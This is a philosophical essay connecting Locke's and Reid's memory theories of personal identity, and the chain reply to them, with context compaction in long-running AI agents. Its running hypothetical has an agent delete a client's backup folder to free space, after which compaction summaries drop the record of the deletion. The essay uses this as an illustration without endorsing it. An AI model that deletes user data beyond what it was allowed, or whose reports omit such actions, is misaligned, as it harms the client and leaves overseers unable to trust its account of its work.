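# Context compaction in AI agents and the memory-chain theory of personal identity

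## Locke's memory theory, Reid's officer and the chain reply

The memory theory of personal identity holds that someone today is the same person as someone in the past because they remember what that past person did or experienced. It goes back to John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid objected in 1785 that the theory contradicts itself, and several twentieth-century philosophers answered him by replacing the single direct memory with a chain of memories.

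An AI agent is a language model that works through a long task with the help of software tools. It can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. When the record of its work outgrows that limit, software replaces the record with something shorter, and the agent carries on from there. This process, called context compaction, raises the question of whether memory connects the agent before the replacement to the agent after it in the way the memory-chain theory requires.

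### Locke's criterion

Locke added his chapter on identity (Book II, chapter 27) to the second edition of the *Essay* in 1694, as Jessica Gordon-Roth recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*. He thought we must say what a person is before we can say what makes a person the same over time. He defined a person as "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and can consider itself the same thinking thing at different times and places. It can do this because consciousness accompanies all its thinking, since nobody perceives anything without perceiving that he perceives it. Locke concluded that a person's identity reaches as far back as this consciousness can extend to past actions and thoughts, so anyone who can recall a past action with the same consciousness he has of his present ones is the person who did it.

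Locke distinguished the person from the man and from the substance. He held that a man is a living animal, and stays the same man as long as the same life continues through changing matter. The substance is whatever does the thinking, material or immaterial. In his best-known example, a prince's soul enters a cobbler's body with all its princely thoughts, and the result is the same man as the cobbler but the same person as the prince. Locke also allowed that two thinking substances might make up one person if consciousness could pass between them, and that one soul might have two persons if one consciousness acted by day and another by night, with nothing shared between them.

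Locke knew that people forget. He wrote that we never have the whole train of our past actions in view at once, and that in sound sleep we have none of it in view. He held that these interruptions cast doubt only on whether the same substance goes on thinking, and that personal identity does not depend on this. An action that no effort will ever bring back is a harder case, because Locke wrote that a self owns past actions as far as its consciousness reaches, "and no further".

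Scholars still dispute whether Locke meant memory by "consciousness". Margaret Atherton argues that he cannot have meant only memory, since a person who is remembering nothing at a given moment is still conscious (Gordon-Roth, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Kenneth Winkler and others read Locke as saying that a person extends to whatever past acts he takes to be his own. Reid treated consciousness of the past as memory, and most of the later debate has followed him, so the memory theory is worth discussing whether or not Locke held it.

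The memory theory is also specifically about episodic memory, which is remembering an event itself. Remembering that something was so is semantic memory. Rebecca Copenhaver uses these standard terms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity*. Many people remember that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, but nobody alive remembers the battle itself. A woman may likewise know that she had a third birthday party without remembering the party. Only someone who took part in an event or witnessed it can have an episodic memory of it. The memory theory depends on this condition, which also led Joseph Butler to call Locke's account circular in 1736.

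### Reid's officer

Reid imagined one man at three points in his life. As a boy, he is flogged at school for robbing an orchard. As a young officer on his first campaign, he captures an enemy standard and still remembers the flogging. Late in life, as a general, he remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging. Reid asked his readers to grant only that this could happen, and it plainly could.

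If direct memory settles who is who, the contradiction takes three lines:

1. The general remembers taking the standard, and the officer who took it remembered the flogging; so the general is the officer, and the officer is the boy.
2. If the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, then the general is the boy.
3. The general does not remember the flogging; so the general is not the boy.

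Line 2 relies on the transitivity of identity: if *x* is *y*, and *y* is *z*, then *x* is *z*. The other two lines rely on the two halves of the memory theory, that memory is sufficient for being the same person (line 1) and that it is necessary (line 3). A philosopher who held only one of these would avoid the contradiction, but would no longer have an account of what identity consists in. Defenders of the theory have therefore wanted to keep both halves in some form.

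The example does not depend on its military setting. Eric Olson's version, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, has a student who pays a library fine, the lawyer who remembers paying it, and the old woman who remembers her law career but nothing of her youth. Olson attributes earlier versions of the objection to John Sergeant and George Berkeley. The gap in memory can also be shorter than a day. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) remarked that he could not remember putting on his shirt that morning, which on a strict reading of the direct-memory test would mean that someone else had put it on.

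Reid thought that remembering an action lets a man know that he did it but does not make him the one who did it, so he was not looking for a better memory theory. According to Copenhaver's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he took personal identity to be simple and beyond analysis, and to belong to an immaterial substance without parts. He added that identity could hardly consist in memory, because memories come and go while a person continues to exist. The chain reply addresses only the contradiction in the officer case, so it leaves these objections unanswered.

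### The chain reply

The chain reply does not require a person late in life to remember the earliest stages directly. The general and the boy are the same person because the general remembers being the officer, and the officer remembers being the boy.

H. P. Grice made this move in a 1941 paper. According to The Grice Club's blog post *Locke and Grice on personal identity* (2020), he introduced the "total temporary state", meaning all the experiences one person is having at a given time, and explained a person's identity in terms of a series of such states. Anthony Quinton gave a similar account in 1962, as did John Perry in 1975. Parfit (1982) counted all three, along with Locke and himself, as reductionists, who think that personal identity just consists in certain other facts. He placed Butler and Reid on the opposite side. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017),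 psychological accounts of this general type dominated the discussion for most of the late twentieth and early twenty-first centuries.

Parfit's wording is the most useful. Someone today has direct memory connections with someone twenty years ago if the person today can remember having some of the earlier person's experiences. Without such connections, there may still be continuity of memory, which requires only an overlapping chain of direct memories. Most adults can recall little or nothing of an ordinary day twenty years ago, but Parfit pointed out that on each day since then they remembered some of what had happened the day before. In an earlier essay, Parfit (1973) wrote that memory still connects a man to a single forgotten day if, on every day in between, he remembered the previous one.

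A direct link holds between two stages of a life when the later one remembers something the earlier one did or experienced. A memory chain is a series of stages, each with a direct link to the one before. The general has a direct link to the officer but not to the boy, yet all three belong to one memory chain.

Parfit held that a link in the chain requires enough psychological connections, which he called strong connectedness, so one surviving memory does not suffice. Besides memories, he counted the connection between an intention and the later act that carries it out, and the persistence of a belief or desire.

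### The ancestral of a relation

The chain reply replaces the relation of direct memory with what logicians call its *ancestral*. The term comes from family trees, where "ancestor of" is the ancestral of "parent of". A great-grandmother is an ancestor of her great-grandchild because a finite number of parent-to-child steps leads from her to the child.

Let R(*x*, *y*) mean that stage *x* remembers something that stage *y* did or experienced. The ancestral, written R\*, is then:

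R\*(*x*, *y*) if and only if there are stages *z*₀, *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ, with *n* ≥ 1, such that *z*₀ = *x*, *z*ₙ = *y*, and R(*z*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ₊₁) for every *i* from 0 to *n* − 1.

*x* bears R\* to *y* when a finite chain of direct links leads from *x* back to *y*. Reid's case has two links, so *n* is 2. R(general, officer) and R(officer, boy) are both true, so R\*(general, boy) is true, although R(general, boy) is false.

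R\* is transitive whether or not R is. Suppose that R\*(*x*, *y*) and R\*(*y*, *w*). Then some number *n* of links leads from *x* to *y*, and some number *m* leads from *y* to *w*. Joining the two series at *y* gives a series of *n* + *m* links from *x* to *w*, so R\*(*x*, *w*). Line 3 of Reid's argument then no longer follows, because the lack of a direct link between the general and the boy does not show that they are different people.

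Transitivity is not enough for a theory of identity, however. Identity is also symmetric: if the general is the boy, then the boy is the general. Memory runs only backwards. The general remembers the officer, but the officer remembers nothing of the general, who lies in his future, and chaining such links together does not change their direction. The remedy is to follow links both ways. Olson's statement of the memory criterion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does this with the words "or vice versa". In symbols, let S(*x*, *y*) hold when either R(*x*, *y*) or R(*y*, *x*) holds, and take the ancestral of S. A series of S-links is equally good in either direction, so S\* is symmetric, and the end-to-end argument shows that it is transitive too. (Identity also relates everything to itself, so a stage has to count as trivially linked to itself.)

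Adding "or vice versa" to R before taking the ancestral changes the verdict in ordinary cases. Suppose a man drinks too much at a party and never afterwards remembers the hour after midnight, so no later memory leads back to it. During that hour he still remembered arriving, and the next morning he remembers arriving too, so a chain runs from the morning back to the arrival and then forward to the lost hour. If we had taken the ancestral of R first and added "or vice versa" afterwards, the morning and the lost hour would have stayed unconnected, since neither leads back to the other.

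Two-way links cause a problem when a life divides. If surgeons could transplant the two halves of one brain into two different heads, both patients would remember the same earlier life. S\* would connect them to each other through that earlier life and make them one person, when there are clearly two. Parfit dealt with this by adding that a later person is identical with an earlier one only if no different person is also continuous with the earlier one. He also required the right kind of cause, which bears on whether an apparent memory is a real one.

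Olson notes a further difficulty, that nobody can ever recall anything from dreamless sleep, so a pure memory theory implies that the sleeper in one's bed last night was someone else. He prefers to widen the links from memory to causal dependence among mental states in general, since beliefs persist through the night even when experience does not. The chain reply also gives up a connection that mattered to Locke, between being the person who did a deed and being able to own it. It makes the general the same person as the boy who robbed the orchard, even though the general cannot recall the robbery.

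### Why long-running AI agents pose the question

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next except what someone puts into its context, the text it receives with each call. In their course notes *Can you be selfish without a self?*, Moore and Gottlieb illustrate this with advice from the AI company Anthropic to have one copy of its model Claude write code and another check it. The two copies are calls to the same model with different contexts, and Moore and Gottlieb ask whether they are two agents at all. An agent on a long task raises a similar question across time. Its context window, the limited amount of text the model can use in one call, fills up with instructions, results and the model's own output. The harness, the software that assembles the context, then replaces the accumulated history with something shorter, which is called compaction. Each run from one compaction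 to the next is a stage. A third stage may start with an account of what the second did and no trace of the first, which is roughly the general's position. One can ask whether such stages form a chain without assuming that present agents are persons or conscious, but the claim that the chain makes them one *person* would need that assumption.

Whether the chain reply carries over to agents depends on three questions:

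- Is a summary a link? The later stage reads an account of what the earlier stage did, whereas the chain reply asks for a memory of having done it.
- How much loss breaks a link? Reid's general had one memory of the officer's campaign, and Parfit would have wanted more than one.
- Does responsibility pass along the chain? If the general is the boy, he may still have to keep a promise the boy made, or answer for the orchard, after forgetting both; Locke, who tied just punishment to consciousness of the deed, would have disagreed.

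## What pruning, summarizing and deleting pass on to the next stage

A later stage can be linked to an earlier one only through something passed between them. This usually has to be in the context that the harness builds for the new stage, or in records that the agent can open from there. Some compaction operations copy part of the earlier context and discard the rest, while others replace it with new text.

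In a hypothetical case, an agent is moving a client's database to a new server, but the disk is full. The agent lists the contents of a folder named "old_bk", which are the client's backups, and deletes the folder, freeing 40 GB. It then continues the migration until its context window is nearly full.

### Dropping messages and clearing tool outputs

The simplest operation drops the oldest messages and keeps the more recent ones word for word. *Compaction*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its agent-testing software Inspect, describes a version that keeps 80% of the conversation by default, along with the system message and the original input. This version discards more of the oldest messages each time it runs.

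OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), an archived guide for developers, describes a method that instead keeps only the last *N* turns, where a turn is a user message and everything that follows it up to the next user message. In the guide's worked example, a customer reports a red light blinking on a laptop, then mentions an overheating MacBook Pro, and sends three more messages. With *N* set to 3, the context still holds a firmware version and two error codes, but neither the red light nor the make of the machine. OpenAI considers it an advantage that this method never rewords anything, but promises and constraints vanish abruptly once they fall outside the last *N* turns. In the migration case, the record of the deletion would stay complete until it fell outside those turns, and would then disappear from the context entirely.

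Clearing old tool outputs is more selective. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, the software removes the oldest tool results once the prompt passes a threshold, by default 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It keeps the three most recent tool uses with their results and replaces each older result with placeholder text. Unless the developer chooses to clear the older tool calls too, the later context still contains those commands but not their results.

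In the migration case, the command that deleted "old_bk" would stay in the context, but the listing that showed the client's backups would not. An agent can often recover a lost result by running the tool again, for example by rereading a file, but it can't list a folder that has been deleted. A separate setting clears the model's written reasoning from all turns except the latest, so the record of an action can also remain after the reasoning behind it is gone.

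Anthropic's clearing and Inspect's compaction change only what the model receives. The software that runs the agent keeps the full history, so a later stage with access to that history could recover what is missing from its context.

### The rolling summary

Summarizing replaces the older history with a new text about it. On a long task the harness does this repeatedly, and each new summary absorbs the previous one. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, express the process as a formula. At boundary *t*, where *t* = 1, 2, and so on, the compactor C produces the summary

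Mₜ = C(P, Mₜ₋₁, Hₜ, Rₜ)

from four inputs:

- P is the fixed prompt.
- Mₜ₋₁ is the previous summary, and M₀ is empty.
- Hₜ is the history since the last boundary.
- Rₜ is the verbatim tail. (This R has nothing to do with the memory relation R(*x*, *y*).)

The agent then continues from

P ⊕ Mₜ ⊕ Rₜ

where ⊕ means joining texts end to end. The old summary and the history Hₜ are no longer in the context.

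Writing out the first two boundaries shows why the second summary is a summary of a summary:

M₁ = C(P, M₀, H₁, R₁)

M₂ = C(P, M₁, H₂, R₂) = C(P, C(P, M₀, H₁, R₁), H₂, R₂)

In the second line, H₁ appears only inside the inner C, so at the second boundary the compactor works from an account of stage 1's history instead of the history itself. If M₁ omits a fact, M₂ can include it only if it appears again in H₂. If M₁ contains an error, the compactor has no original to check it against. A fact from stage 1 that survives to the tenth boundary has been written out ten times.

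The one small exception is the old tail R₁, which stays in the context word for word during stage 2. Once newer messages follow it, it becomes ordinary history, so the compactor reads this last fragment of stage 1 directly when it writes M₂. After that, the fragment also survives only in summary.

A harness could avoid the nesting by keeping the original messages and summarizing all of them each time. This soon becomes impractical because the compactor also has a limited context window. OpenAI tells developers that the text they send for compaction must fit within the model's window, and the combined history of several stages generally would not. Inspect keeps every message, but when compaction runs a second time, it summarizes only from the existing summary onward.

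In Anthropic's example of developer-side compaction, a history of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to 2,000 or 3,000. Compaction on this scale must remove the exact wording, most of the tool outputs, and anything else the compactor does not select.

The compactor's instructions partly determine what it selects, and they cover more than the past. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 include instructions to record decisions or next steps. Anthropic's default prompt for developer-side compaction has five headings: the task, the current state, important discoveries, next steps, and context to preserve, which includes any promises made to the user. The current state covers completed work and files created, modified or analyzed. The prompt does not mention deleted files, though a compactor might well report the deletion of "old_bk" as completed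 work.

### What the tail, the summary and the prompt contribute

The verbatim tail gives consecutive stages an exact overlap, because the same messages end one stage and begin the next. The overlap is usually short. Min and Chen kept one action and its result in their experiments. Anthropic's developer-side compaction replaces the entire history and leaves no tail, but its *Compaction overview* describes a newer option that keeps recent turns word for word. A tail preserves the record of the deletion only if the deletion was among the last things the agent did.

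The summary overlaps with the earlier stage in content, even if the two share no sentences, because it can cover events from any part of the history it replaces. In the formula, it is the only connection to anything before the tail.

The fixed prompt, P, is the same at the start of every stage whatever the agent has done, so it contains no record of the agent's past. Two companies could start separate agents with identical prompts, and those agents would share all of P without having any history with each other. If sharing P were enough for a direct link, every agent ever started with that prompt would be directly linked to all the others.

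Harnesses also differ in what they put into P. Min and Chen include the user's task, so every stage receives it unchanged. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to work with compaction, rebuilds the context from the system prompt, the summary and the last two turns. Its formula omits the user's original instruction after the first boundary, so the instruction reaches later stages only through the summary. If a later stage has the task, this shows that something has come through from stage 1 in *CompactionRL*, but it is not evidence of memory in Min and Chen's design.

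Any harness that keeps a tail passes at least one item from each stage to the next, even if the summary is useless. If one surviving item were enough for a direct link, such a chain could never break. Parfit avoids this result by requiring strong connectedness, which takes more than a single item.

### Summaries that users cannot read or change

Users can read the summaries that Anthropic's models write. According to *Compaction*, Amazon's documentation for running these models on its cloud service, AWS, the newest version of these summaries comes with a digital signature. Developers must send the summary back unchanged, or they get an error. They can still influence its content beforehand by replacing the default instructions to the compactor with their own.

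OpenAI's compaction returns an encrypted item, which the company describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The item carries "key prior state and reasoning" into the next context window, and some items from the old window may also carry over unchanged. The documentation refers once to the model producing "the summary", so the encrypted content may be ordinary prose. The formula still applies, with the encrypted item as Mₜ.

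A user could not look inside such an item to check whether it included the deletion. The user could ask the agent, but its answer would be indirect evidence, since a model can have something in its context and fail to report it. This makes links harder to verify, but it does not count against their existence, since nobody could read the officer's memory of the flogging either.

### Merging, updating and deleting stored entries

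A memory store holds records outside the context window, so compaction doesn't have to touch it. Some harnesses use one to preserve material that compaction might remove. Inspect warns the model when the context is nearly full, so that the model can write important information to files. Inspect then replaces the saved content in the message history with a note of what the model saved.

Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a feature, still in research preview, for tidying memory stores as they grow. It takes an existing store and 1 to 100 transcripts of past sessions and produces a new store, merging duplicates and replacing stale or contradicted entries with the latest value. The old store remains intact, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one.

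OpenAI's *Memories* describes a similar system in its coding agent Codex, which turns earlier conversations into local files in the background and lets users inspect them. The technology site Thurrott reports that ChatGPT also curates memories in the background, using a system OpenAI calls Dreaming V3. OpenAI intends it partly to keep memories current, since an entry about a birthday party planned for next Saturday is out of date once that day has passed. Users can review a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI's help page warns that the summary may not include every detail the memory can draw on.

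Merging, deleting and updating entries each lose something different. When a system merges two entries that report the same thing, the new store may no longer show that it happened twice. Deletion removes an entry altogether. Updating causes the loss that matters most for a memory theory, because it can remove the record of an event while leaving every remaining entry true. Suppose the migrating agent's store contains the entry "client backups are in old_bk". After the agent deletes the backups, an update changes the entry to "no backups on this disk". The new entry is correct, but neither version records that the agent deleted anything. A system that keeps only the latest values preserves semantic memory, which is knowledge of how things are, but loses episodic memory, which is the record of what happened. An agent could therefore start from an accurate store and have no link to any of its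 earlier actions.

An agent that receives only the new store cannot work out what changed, though a person can if the old store and the session transcripts still exist.

### Eviction from the cached attention state

The last operation, eviction, deletes part of the model's working state. As a transformer (the usual kind of language model) processes text, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value, which the model uses to relate later tokens to earlier ones. Storing them in a cache avoids computing them again, but the cache grows with the text. Eviction shrinks it by deleting the keys and values of some tokens, for example those that have received little attention from recent tokens.

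Pruning the cache removes the keys and values of some tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. It adds no new text and doesn't change the transcript a user sees. The model can no longer use the removed tokens directly. To restore them, the harness would have to keep the original text and run it through the model again.

Eviction can still leave an indirect trace. Above the first layer, a token's key and value depend partly on the tokens before it. Suppose the cache loses the listing of "old_bk" but keeps the sentence the agent wrote right after reading it. The model computed that sentence's keys and values while the listing was still available, so they may partly reflect it. When a harness clears text from the context instead, the model normally has to reprocess everything after the gap without the missing text. Anthropic notes that clearing tool results makes the cached version of the prompt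 unusable for this reason. It is doubtful that the trace left by eviction contains anything as definite as whose backups were in the folder, and what it contains would vary from case to case.

### Who writes the summary

In *CompactionRL*, the agent's own model writes the summary. When the context is nearly full, the harness appends a request for a summary to the current history, and the model answers it like any other message. Writing the summary is therefore the last step of a stage.

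Li and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. They gave the work and the summaries the same final reward, based on whether the agent completed the task correctly. They chose not to reward the quality of the summaries separately, because they thought a hand-made measure might not identify the details useful for continuing. A model trained this way learns to pass on what helps finish the job. If the migration succeeded, a summary that left out the deleted backups would receive the same reward as one that mentioned them.

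Anthropic's developer-side compaction also adds a message to the agent's own conversation, requesting a summary that will allow "you (or another instance of yourself)" to resume the work. Anthropic's *Compaction* documents an earlier version that runs on the company's servers, whose default prompt uses only "you". The wording leaves open whether the reader of a summary is the same agent as its writer.

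A harness can also make a separate call to a compactor. Min and Chen did this with the same model as agent and compactor in each experiment, a design they describe as standard in current systems. The compactor can also be a different model. Inspect's documentation shows a smaller OpenAI model writing the summaries, and Codex has separate settings for the models that extract and consolidate its memories.

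Li and colleagues tested whether the choice of summarizing model affects an agent's performance. They kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the working agent and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, the agent solved 50.5% of the tasks with its own summaries, 55.5% with those of Qwen3.5-27B and 49.0% with those of Qwen3-30B-A3B. An agent therefore does not necessarily work best from its own summaries. This result has no direct bearing on memory, however, since a man might learn more about his first campaign from a good historian than from his own diary and still not remember the events the historian described.

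### Why stages are the units

Single model calls are too short to use as the linked units, because an action usually spans more than one call. In the migration case, one call produces the command to delete the folder, the harness carries it out, and only the next call receives the result.

Treating each call as a separate stage would also hide the problem that Reid's case raises. Each call receives the full text of the earlier calls made since the last compaction. If text in the context can count as memory at all, each call has a direct link to all of those earlier calls, and none is in the general's position. Dividing the agent's work into stages at each compaction puts the boundaries where text is lost.

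Where a stage ends is partly a matter of convention. By default, Inspect compacts at 90% of the context window, and the earlier version of Anthropic's server-side compaction does so at 150,000 tokens. In one of its code examples, Anthropic suggests letting the developer's program choose natural breaks, such as after every few customer tickets. The boundary can also blur, because Anthropic's newest version can write the summary in the background while the agent keeps working. The division into stages suits the rolling summary best. When a harness trims old messages at every turn, as in OpenAI's 2025 guide, a stage lasts little more than a turn.

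### The migration as Reid's case

The hypothetical migration becomes a version of Reid's story if it runs over three stages with a rolling summary. This version assumes that the verbatim tails contain only routine copying commands. The last summary mentions a schema, which is the layout of a database's tables.

| Stage | Summary it starts from | What the agent does | Reid's character |
|---|---|---|---|
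| 1 | none | deletes the client's backup folder and begins the migration | the boy |
| 2 | "deleted backup folder, 40 GB freed" | sets up a new schema and copies most of the data | the officer |
| 3 | "migration 80% complete, schema from stage 2 in use" | copies the rest | the general |

Stage 2 has the line about the backup folder in its context while it sets up the schema, just as the officer still remembers the flogging when he takes the standard. At the second boundary, the compactor receives that line as part of M₁ and leaves it out of M₂. Stage 3 therefore starts with an account of stage 2's work and nothing about the deletion. If summaries can supply direct links, stage 3 is directly linked to stage 2 and stage 2 to stage 1, so all three belong to one memory chain even though stage 3 has no direct link to stage 1.

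Reid stipulated that the general had forgotten, but in the migration the forgetting has a definite time and cause. One more line in M₂ would have given stage 3 a direct link to stage 1, and the case would not have had Reid's structure.

The links also hold less than the officer's memory. "Deleted backup folder, 40 GB freed" records an event but omits whose backups they were and why the agent deleted them. "Schema from stage 2 in use" describes the present state of the database and where part of it came from, but hardly records an event. Having that note is closer to knowing that Napoleon lost at Waterloo than to remembering the battle.

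## Whether reading a summary can count as remembering

Stage 2 of the migration starts with the line "deleted backup folder, 40 GB freed" in its context. It can report the deletion to the client, and it won't waste time looking for the folder. This is memory in a broad sense. Andonovski and Michaelian (2025), in *Memory*, define memory as a capacity through which past experience shapes an agent's behavior, and stage 1's work shapes what stage 2 does. But that definition also covers knowing how to ride a bicycle, and the chain reply needs memory of particular events. A simple argument suggests that no summary can supply such memory.

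### Learning that one did something

A summary is a report, and learning from a report that you did something is not the same as remembering doing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017), someone who knows that he visited the CN Tower as a child only because his parents told him has a semantic memory of the visit, not an episodic one. Likewise, stage 2 does not remember the deletion just because the summary correctly records it.

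Having written the report oneself makes no difference. Hoerl, in *Causal Theories of Memory*, imagines a woman who has forgotten her first kiss and reads about it in a diary she kept at the time. The kiss led to the diary entry, and the entry gives her a correct idea of the kiss, but she does not remember it. In a second version, reading the entry brings the memory back. Something must then have survived in her, and the entry only prompted it.

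Stage 2 matches the first version of the story. At the boundary, the harness removed the command, the folder listing and the model's reasoning from the context. The model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) did not change during the work, so they hold no record of the deletion either. Unless the verbatim tail includes the deletion or the agent can open an old record, there is no stored memory for the summary to prompt. If the client asks whose backups were deleted, stage 2 can only repeat the summary's line, guess or look elsewhere.

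A summary also allows a kind of mistake that memory normally rules out. In *Persons and Their Pasts*, Shoemaker (1970) pointed out that a man who accurately remembers shouting something cannot be wrong about who shouted, though he might mistake a stranger in the crowd for his friend John. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. The line "deleted backup folder" has no grammatical subject. If the client had deleted the folder herself and told the agent, a compactor might have written the same words, and stage 2 could have read them correctly and still been wrong about who deleted it. Stage 1 was less likely to make this mistake because its context included the command as part of its own output.

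### Traces of the original event

The obvious defense of summaries is that the events caused them. If the agent had deleted its log files instead, the summary would probably have mentioned log files, so stage 2's knowledge is no lucky guess. In 1966 C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher argued that a causal connection of the right sort is what separates remembering an event from merely being right about it. Their theory came to dominate the philosophy of memory, according to Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the causal theory*. Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, quote its three conditions, which in simpler words are:

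1. The person represents the past thing accurately, within certain limits.
2. If the thing was public, such as a car accident, the person observed it. If it was private, such as an itch, it was the person's own.
3. The person's experience of the thing helped to produce a state, or a series of states, in that person, which in turn helped to produce the present representation.

A true summary can meet the first condition. We can apply the second only if we already know whether stage 2 is the one that observed the deletion, which the memory chain is supposed to determine. The third seems to be met, because the deletion produced a tool result that affected the summary, and the summary affects what stage 2 says.

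Martin and Deutscher saw that this kind of causal descent is not enough for remembering. In one of their cases, Kent tells Gray about an accident he was in. A second accident then wipes out Kent's memory of the first. After Gray tells him the story, Kent can describe the first accident again. A causal chain runs from the accident through Gray and back to Kent, but Kent does not remember the accident. Stage 2's position is close to Kent's, with a compactor in Gray's place.

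To exclude such cases, they added further requirements to the third condition. One limits how much a prompt may supply. A few words from Gray might remind Kent of the accident, but Kent is not remembering if everything he says comes from Gray. Another requires the experience to leave behind "a structural analogue of the thing remembered", roughly a trace with a feature for every detail the person can accurately relate. A summary easily passes this test, because every detail that stage 2 can relate about the deletion corresponds to some word in the summary. But it seems to fail the limit on prompting, because stage 2 can say nothing about the deletion that the summary did not supply.

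This failure depends on treating the summary as a prompt rather than as the store from which the agent remembers. People can recall only what their brains have kept, yet we would not say that their brains prompt them. Two further cases from Martin and Deutscher help show the difference. In the first, a chemistry student who cannot remember some formulae burns them into his palm with a hot needle and reads them by touch during the examination. The causal chain never leaves his body, but he remembers only what he inscribed, not what he read in the book. In the second, imaginary creatures receive factory-made metal boxes at birth and can remember nothing when separated from them. While connected, they remember as we do, without asking the boxes questions, and Martin and Deutscher count this as genuine remembering.

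Being outside the model therefore does not disqualify a summary. On Sutton and Windhorst's reading, the creatures remember because the box is their means of remembering, whereas the student first consults a record and then interprets it. A language model resembles the creatures in one way, because the summary is part of the input to every computation and the model does not have to look it up. But the creatures' own experiences leave the traces in their boxes, whereas a compactor has to read a transcript and write the summary. Hoerl finds a similar difference between the diary and a real memory trace. The kiss did not produce the entry by itself, because the woman had to write it, and the entry does not give her any idea of the kiss until she reads it. A summary also has to be written, so on a strict version of the causal theory it is a record of the event and not a memory trace.

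### Recall as reconstruction

Human memory also rewrites the past to some extent, which makes the act of writing a summary matter less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes boundary extension, in which people see part of a scene and later remember portions that lay outside their view. In *Propping up the Causal Theory*, Langland-Hassan reports that critics of the causal theory also point out that several past experiences can shape one memory trace, which makes it hard to say which event the trace belongs to. Summaries merge events openly, for example when one line covers five attempts to restart a server.

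Simulation theorists conclude that remembering an event does not require a causal connection to it. Kourken Michaelian argued in 2016 that a single mental system constructs both our memories of past events and our images of future ones. The system often draws on traces of the event it represents, but it does not have to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his view, someone who accurately imagines an event from his past by a reliable process is remembering it. Felipe De Brigard's 2014 version treats remembering as one function of a system that constructs possible past events, including some that never happened.

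If this is right, stage 2 can remember the deletion with only a report to work from, but only if it constructs an accurate representation of the deletion by a process that is usually accurate. That process includes both the compactor and the model that reads the summary, because mistakes by either can affect the result. If a compactor often invented entries, even its true ones would be what Michaelian calls veridical confabulation, which is accurate only by luck. So whether a summary meets this theory's requirements depends partly on measured error rates.

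Simulation theory treats remembering as a kind of imagining. Many philosophers and psychologists think remembering includes a feeling of reliving the event, and reading a summary may not produce that feeling. A model can state that it deleted a folder without imagining or reliving the deletion, and claiming that it relives the deletion assumes that it has experiences. A simulation theorist who considers the feeling essential would have to make that assumption before counting any summary as memory.

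Even if reading a summary counts as remembering under the simulation theory, the theory gives little support to a memory chain. A different agent that received an accurate briefing about stage 1's work could construct the same representation of the deletion as stage 2, by an equally reliable process. The simulation theory can deny that this agent remembers the deletion, because it defines this sort of memory as memory of events in one's *own* past. A chain theorist cannot use that answer, because the chain was meant to determine whether the deletion belongs to stage 2's own past.

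### Butler's circle and Shoemaker's quasi-memory

Joseph Butler raised this kind of objection when he charged Locke with circularity. He thought it self-evident that consciousness of personal identity "presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute, personal identity". Knowing something does not make it true, because it had to be true before anyone could know it. Butler thought that remembering likewise presupposes identity and so cannot create it. The general may seem to remember capturing the standard, but to say that he really remembers it already implies that he is the man who captured it. Shoemaker compares a memory theory of identity to defining "red" by the rule that if someone knows a thing is red, then it is red. The rule is true, but it cannot explain what red is to anyone who does not already know.

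The migration example may have the same circularity problem. Suppose stage 2 can remember deleting the folder only if it is the same agent as stage 1. Then its memory cannot be what makes the two stages one agent.

Shoemaker avoided the circle by introducing *quasi-memory*. A person quasi-remembers an event if his present state of mind corresponds to a past state in which someone, not necessarily himself, was aware of the event. Ordinary memory is the special case in which the two people are the same. Because the definition doesn't specify whose past state it was, a theory of personal identity can use quasi-memory without assuming the identity it sets out to explain.

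Quasi-memory would be nearly worthless if it required only correspondence, and Shoemaker gives an example. While doing one thing, A quasi-remembers an action done just before. Later, B has a quasi-memory that matches A's whole state of mind. It will seem to B that one person did both things, one after the other, although two different people may have done them and nothing is wrong with B's quasi-memory. A summary can mislead in the same way. "Deleted the backups, then set up the schema" would read the same if one agent had deleted the backups and handed its notes to another, which then set up the schema.

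He therefore considered a stronger version, in which the past state must also cause the present one through what he called an M-type causal chain. Such a chain must be as similar as possible to the causal chains behind actual remembering. This let him restate the chain reply. A person's total mental state is everything in his mind at one time, much like Grice's total temporary state. Two such states are *directly M-connected* if the later one contains a quasi-memory that an M-type chain links to the earlier one. They are *M-connected* if they are directly M-connected, or if each is M-connected to some third state.

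The second definition links states through a chain of quasi-memories, instead of memories, that can be followed in either direction. If one person divided into two, the chain would therefore connect the two to each other, and the definition would make them the same person. Shoemaker's solution, which is similar to Parfit's, is that M-connected states belong to the same person unless the chain between them has branched. As far as anyone knows, branching never happens in people, but it can easily happen with agents, since two of them can start from one summary.

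John McDowell has argued that the newer theories remain open to an objection like Butler's. *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009) defends them by distinguishing two types of immunity to error through misidentification. But even if Shoemaker's reply succeeds, it does not help with the diary, because a quasi-memory can be of someone else's past but must still reach the present in the right way. Shoemaker denied that people quasi-remember what they infer from diaries, photographs or rock strata. He also denied that it counts as quasi-memory when, as in a version of Kent's story, I know about an event I have forgotten only because you repeat what I once told you.

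In Shoemaker's account, someone who quasi-remembers an action from the inside can be wrong about having done it only if the causal chain has branched. With a summary, stage 2 can make this mistake without any branching, because the wording of a line like "deleted backup folder" can mislead it about who did the deleting.

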